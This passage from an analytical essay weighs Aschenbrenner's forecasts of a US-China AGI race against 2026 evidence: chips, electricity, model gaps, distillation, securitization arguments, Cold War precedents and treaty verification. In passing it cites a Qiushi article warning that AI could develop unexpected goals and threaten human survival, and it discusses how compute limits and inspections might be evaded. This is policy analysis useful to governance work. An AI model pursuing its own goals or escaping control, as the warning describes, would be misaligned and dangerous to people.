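Chinese companies have become more open about their ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a speech that AGI was a near certainty and superintelligence the next step. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) describes the speech as a departure for a major Chinese technology company. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. By November 2026 the Chinese lab Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

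The idea of an intelligence explosion has also appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an article on the challenges of governing AI globally, warned that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative, as jacquesthibs reports. The article may represent only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down.

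Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders who understood the intelligence explosion to want to reach it first. The *Qiushi* article treats an intelligence explosion as a danger, though an official could fear losing control of AI and still want China to have it before America does. Other Party writing discusses AI in more practical terms. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a collection of essays in the Party theory magazine 红旗文稿, one contributor described AI as a tool of production and warned that mystifying it could lead to strategic mistakes.

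### What published plans can reveal

Published plans are fairly good evidence of whether China has an open national effort to build AGI. If Xi wanted the whole country to pursue AGI, he would have to tell ministries, provinces and state banks, which learn what he wants from documents like the AI+ plan. The lack of any such instruction suggests that no open mobilization is under way.

A secret program would not appear in those documents, just as the Manhattan Project did not appear in American ones. A large program would be hard to hide, though. A project able to overtake the American labs would need a big share of China's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that lost them would notice. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sudden concentration of resources along with a change in official language. A smaller program, perhaps inside one lab, could escape notice.

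Aschenbrenner's forecast is about what Chinese leaders will want in 2028, and no document can show that. He expected the early automation of software engineering, soaring AI revenue and enormous data centers to get Beijing's attention. Much of this has begun, but Beijing's visible response so far is a phrase in a Five-Year Plan and some warnings about risk. That counts somewhat against him, though he did not say how quickly Beijing would react. Chinese readers can also now find his argument in their own language. In *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a Sina Finance column, 余 (2026) summarized *Situational Awareness* and judged that events were moving in the direction Aschenbrenner had predicted.

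### Chips, electricity and money

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote of China's chips, "7nm is enough!" Chinese companies cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make more advanced chips, but he thought they could afford to use worse ones. By his figures, manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips made up 50% to 60% of the cost of a data center. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore add at most 24% (2 × 0.2 × 0.6) to the cost of the data center.

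The number of chips China can make has turned out to be a bigger problem than their price. Aschenbrenner had called China's ability to make enough 7-nanometer chips a "critical open question". *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee in April, identified the capacity to make advanced chips as China's main near-term bottleneck. Chinese factories have to use older machines and pattern each layer several times, which spoils many chips. Output is rising nonetheless. Chinese chips had about 41% of the home market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. But in June the contributor to 红旗文稿 conceded that China still depended on foreigners for high-end training chips.

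Chan told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not AGI. But he described their drive for self-sufficiency in chips as "Manhattan Project-like" and said that American export controls had greatly accelerated it. That gives some support to critics who think an American crash program would provoke a Chinese one. It also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because China would have the chips if its policymakers later decided to pursue AGI.

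Aschenbrenner's claim about electricity has held up best. By his count, China had taken a decade to build the equivalent of the whole American power grid. According to Chan, it has since done so again in four years. In 2025 China added more than 540 gigawatts, about 80% of it solar and wind. The remaining 108 gigawatts or so would by themselves exceed the 100 that Aschenbrenner wanted for his largest cluster, although the rest of the economy needs power too. However, he thought power would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and in China chips have been the greater limit.

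American companies are still spending far more than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, by Chan's figures. In April he put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Company forecasts that Fortune reported in October total as much as $740 billion. If AGI depends mainly on the size of the training run, China's spending does not yet suggest that it intends to get there first.

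### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have nevertheless come close to American ones. In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked the best of them with those of second-tier American labs. On November 4, 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone could download the trained model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi matched the score of a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had not released a better model.

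Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks a broad index of capabilities. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate | How far the best open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
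| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate how good open-weight models are. These models are also an imperfect stand-in for China, since some are American and a Chinese company may not release its best model. American labs have unreleased models too. Still, every estimate of the gap is well short of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. He was right that China could compete, but it has come this close without the national mobilization he expected to be necessary, so a small gap is poor evidence that Beijing is racing.

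Aschenbrenner would attribute much of this to theft, since he expected Chinese spies to take the American labs' algorithms. The clearest leak so far has been through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Unlike the espionage he feared, distillation can be done by asking a model questions through ordinary accounts, so guards and a secure site would not stop it while customers could still buy access to the model.

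Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan, whose testimony predates the September advisory, thinks distillation can improve a model only so far. He credits Chinese labs with advances of their own, such as DeepSeek's more efficient way of processing long texts, and mentions smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Access to those chips and that computing power weakens the case for 7-nanometer chips, since a good Chinese model may rely little on chips made in China.

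If distillation matters as much as US officials think, Chinese labs depend on American labs to go first, and every American advance helps them. This fits the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions from China in 2024, which Gwern summarizes in a comment on Lovely's article. Hsu met people who were content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy it cheaply. The Project could slow Chinese labs down by keeping its best models off the market, though American labs would lose revenue that helps pay for the next models. If Chinese labs are improving mostly through their own research, keeping American models secret would delay them much less.

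## Historical precedents and proposals for international agreement

What Americans say may influence whether China races to build AGI. Gideon Futerman made this idea central to *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), an essay he posted under a username on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, before he co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*. He argues that *Situational Awareness* helps create the race it claims to predict, because once officials believe that the country's survival depends on having AGI first, they will race "even if there is no real competitor".

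### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Futerman relies on the theory of securitization, in which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and extraordinary measures become acceptable. He imagines a coal plant whose smoke kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighboring country to bomb the plant. If a missile from the same place killed five people, the neighbor might well bomb the launcher. A missile also shows hostile intent, so presentation alone doesn't explain the different reactions, but the number of deaths clearly doesn't determine what states treat as a security threat.

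A speaker can present a threat as a danger to the nation or to all of humanity. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one clearly describes the danger from AGI itself.

Futerman bases his view that the choice matters on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto. Sears studied ten cases in which people tried to persuade the great powers that humanity was in danger: international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. By Futerman's account, they mostly failed where governments worried more about their own nation's survival and power.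 They had some success with the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nonproliferation and biological weapons. The application to Aschenbrenner is Futerman's own, since Sears died in March 2023, according to the obituary *Nathan A. Sears*.

The ten cases are a small sample, and they overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. They also leave cause and effect unclear, because a technology's military value may lead governments both to talk about national security and to refuse to give the technology up. Militaries did not need the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States already had a nuclear arsenal to deter attack. The superpowers backed nonproliferation largely for their own security, because it kept nuclear weapons from other countries while they kept theirs. States seem to cooperate most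 easily when they have little use for what is banned or when the ban mainly restricts others. Superintelligence as Aschenbrenner describes it meets neither condition, so the successes are less encouraging than Futerman suggests.

### Two mistaken races

Futerman has better evidence for the narrower claim that security officials can easily believe they are in a race when they are not. He mentions the missile gap and the last part of the Manhattan Project.

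In 1958, a year after Sputnik's launch, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers. Even that was too high according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whose account of the Cold War Aschenbrenner recommends. He put the true figure at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The United States nevertheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

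By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Aschenbrenner could take this as a warning about rivals who start late. A critic could answer that the Soviets were reacting to the American buildup. Either way, better intelligence corrected the earlier American overestimate of Soviet missiles within a few years, which is a reason to examine closely what China is doing before starting a crash program.

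The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. German officials had decided by mid-1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb program, but the Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project as a result. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place on July 16, 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

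The United States was still at war with Japan, so it had another reason to finish the bomb. The episode is therefore weak evidence that officials imagine races, but it is good evidence that a project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. It also shows how little influence scientists may have by then. Aschenbrenner compares his circle to "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". Leo Szilard had helped start the bomb project, and in July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, treats the bomb as a warning about how the world adopts a dangerous technology and then cannot get rid of it.

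Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to pause for safety once it has a healthy lead. Futerman objects that officials who had spent years treating supremacy as a matter of survival would find it very hard to stop.

### Narratives or incentives

Stephen Clare, replying to Futerman on the forum, objected that Futerman treats the problem as a choice between narratives and neglects incentives. Clare argued that if AGI really would give one country lasting dominance, governments will want it however anyone describes it. Futerman had accused Aschenbrenner of barely considering the alternatives, but Clare pointed out that Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it as unstable. Futerman admitted that he was "not actually sure how I missed that paragraph", but still thought Aschenbrenner had given too little reason for dismissing a treaty.

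Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner is far too dismissive of cooperation, but wanted Futerman to show that a national-security approach is more dangerous, on balance, than an agreement that might collapse. A failed agreement could let dangerous AI spread or leave an authoritarian government in a strong position.

Incentives depend on beliefs because no government has seen a superintelligence and each must guess what it would do. An essay can change those guesses. Clare is right that this doesn't make the guesses false, so Futerman still has to argue about the technology itself.

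In the same essay, Futerman makes an early version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger of war gives both countries a reason to hold back. This argument is more persuasive than his case against national-security language because it relies on national security and doesn't require officials to put humanity before the nation. But its reliance on national security also weakens that case.

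### Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty

Aschenbrenner objects to an international agreement on the grounds that leaders who took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind permanently. Each signatory would be tempted by breakout, a secret or sudden effort to gain what the agreement forbids, and would expect the other to be tempted too.

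In a footnote, Aschenbrenner compares this with the Cold War. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had had none, a small secret arsenal would have been decisive. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble the zero-warhead case, with the added difficulty that the technology is changing fast. He cites the naval limits after the First World War as agreements that made matters worse under such conditions. He also questions how well climate treaties have worked, even though he considers climate a much easier problem.

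Aschenbrenner's naval comparison is more doubtful than his comparison with warheads, which is his best argument. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of five powers, and its limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given the required two years' notice. The treaty did not prevent war, and navies spent their money on ships it did not cap. But an AI agreement that lasted even five years would give safety researchers ten times as long as the six-month pause Aschenbrenner hopes for. He would have to answer that AI moves faster than shipbuilding. A battleship took years to build, so a country that saw its rival start one had time to respond.

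Climate is also a poor comparison because cutting emissions means changing how billions of people travel, heat their homes and grow food. A halt to the largest AI projects would directly restrict a few companies and governments, though investors would lose a great deal. Sabotaging a climate treaty also doesn't bring anyone military dominance, but this difference favors Aschenbrenner's argument.

Aschenbrenner claims that leading first and offering terms afterwards is the only approach that has been "shown to work", citing nuclear nonproliferation. The United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building weapons. But neither this offer nor the American lead persuaded the Soviet Union or China to forgo the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. China tested one in 1964 against the wishes of both superpowers, and joined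 the Nonproliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. There would be inspections, and no country could veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and it objected to losing its veto and to the scale of the inspections. It abstained when the commission voted for the plan that December, and the plan never took effect.

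Futerman argues that the Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet. An agreement to stop now would therefore not require China to remain weaker while it waited for the United States to disarm. Aschenbrenner would make his offer when the two sides were most unequal, repeating one of the conditions that contributed to the Baruch Plan's failure.

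Moving earlier would remove only some of the obstacles. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 and might have rejected any terms. Beijing could also dislike an early freeze, because American labs are still ahead and own far more chips. Futerman adds that officials drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, so even short timelines leave time for a treaty. But those negotiations failed, so they don't show how long it takes to reach an agreement.

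### What inspectors could check

Futerman also argues that a project as large as Aschenbrenner describes would be hard to hide. A 100-gigawatt cluster would be visible from space. This is a good answer to concerns about secret cheating on that scale, but a country could also leave an agreement openly and rush to build superintelligence. Inspection can help in that case only if the rules keep each country far enough from superintelligence that others have time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, even though inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying.

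Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because few factories can make them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing as well as where they are. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it and compare the results with the snapshots. If the records were false or incomplete, the two would not match.

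This would be harder in China today than in 2023. Chinese factories make a growing share of the country's chips, so an agreement could not rely on Nvidia's sales records. Hundreds of thousands of chips scattered among small data centers are also harder to track than one giant cluster. An intelligence explosion would also depend on more than training. A lab could run thousands of automated researchers on chips that normally answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to know what those chips were doing too.

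The convention banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections to detect violations. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

Verification becomes harder as training requires less computing power, and more inspectors cannot fix this. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today and better algorithms cut this number sixfold every year, the same project would need about 2,800 chips after two years and about 13 after five, which is below the limit. If the number fell only threefold a year, it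 would take eight years to drop below the limit.

The limit would therefore provide only temporary protection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that changes in how developers build AI could make their treaty less effective, and they would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the rules harder to verify. The ban would slow the fall in the number of chips a dangerous project needs, but a new algorithm can be stored in a short file or memorized, so governments would have to watch researchers closely to enforce it. Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout is much more serious if the agreement begins when a dangerous project needs a thousand chips rather than a hundred thousand.

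### Tool AI or a verified ban

Tegmark's alternative would require less of governments at first. In *The Hopium Wars* he recommends going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would set its own safety standards, as countries do for medicines and aircraft, with stricter rules for riskier systems. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. Tegmark bases this requirement on the one for nuclear reactors, for which he puts the accepted risk of a meltdown below 0.0001% a year. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale.

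He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards independently and out of self-interest. The two countries could then harmonize their standards and press others to follow. No government would have to trust a rival or admit foreign inspectors at the start.

The weakness is the order of the steps. A country that bans an unsafe medicine benefits even if its neighbors still allow it, because its own citizens stop taking it. If the United States stopped uncontrollable AGI at home and China did not, Americans would still be in danger. Tegmark could reply that China also has an interest in keeping control. That works if both governments agree that AGI is uncontrollable, but a leader who thinks his own engineers can control it will see the standard as an advantage for the other side. Domestic regulators also rarely have much authority over secret military programs, where governments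 are most likely to make exceptions.

A verified ban on superintelligence projects would require much more. The United States would have to give up a lead, China would have to let foreigners inspect its data centers, and both would have to hold their armed forces to the ban. In exchange, each would have evidence about the other's behavior. Such an agreement can work even if the governments disagree about how controllable AGI is, provided each would rather stop than race.

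National standards and international inspections could be stages of one policy. The standards would create registers of chips and reports on training runs, which inspectors could later check. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the 2025 call for global "red lines" on AI asked for a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee them, but left the details to governments.

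### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments discussed AI extensively in 2026, but the main initiatives put no limit on superintelligence. One of them was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, he emphasized sharing the technology, especially with developing countries. The organization could someday host negotiations on limits.

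On September 21, as leaders gathered at the United Nations, a group of governments issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that leaders of more than 20 countries wanted binding safety measures because AI might develop faster than people's ability to control it. The call is not itself binding. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the signatories and reports that the United States and China were missing. Without those two countries, the signatories could regulate AI within their own borders but could not stop the race that Aschenbrenner describes.

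Xi visited Washington that same week, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

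The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not slow either country down. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release. Sharing testing methods would be a modest start on the standards Tegmark wants the two countries to harmonize.

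Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risks little by calling for coordination as long as Trump refuses, so his call does not show that China would accept inspections.

The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on one rule, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the rule would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The rule also covers only how armies use AI and leaves both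 countries free to build whatever AI they like.

Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also argues that American labs must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Futerman's argument implies that a government is less likely to cooperate with its rival if it treats AI as a national-security contest. The US government treats AI this way and still cooperated to some extent, but only where doing so did not require it to slow down.
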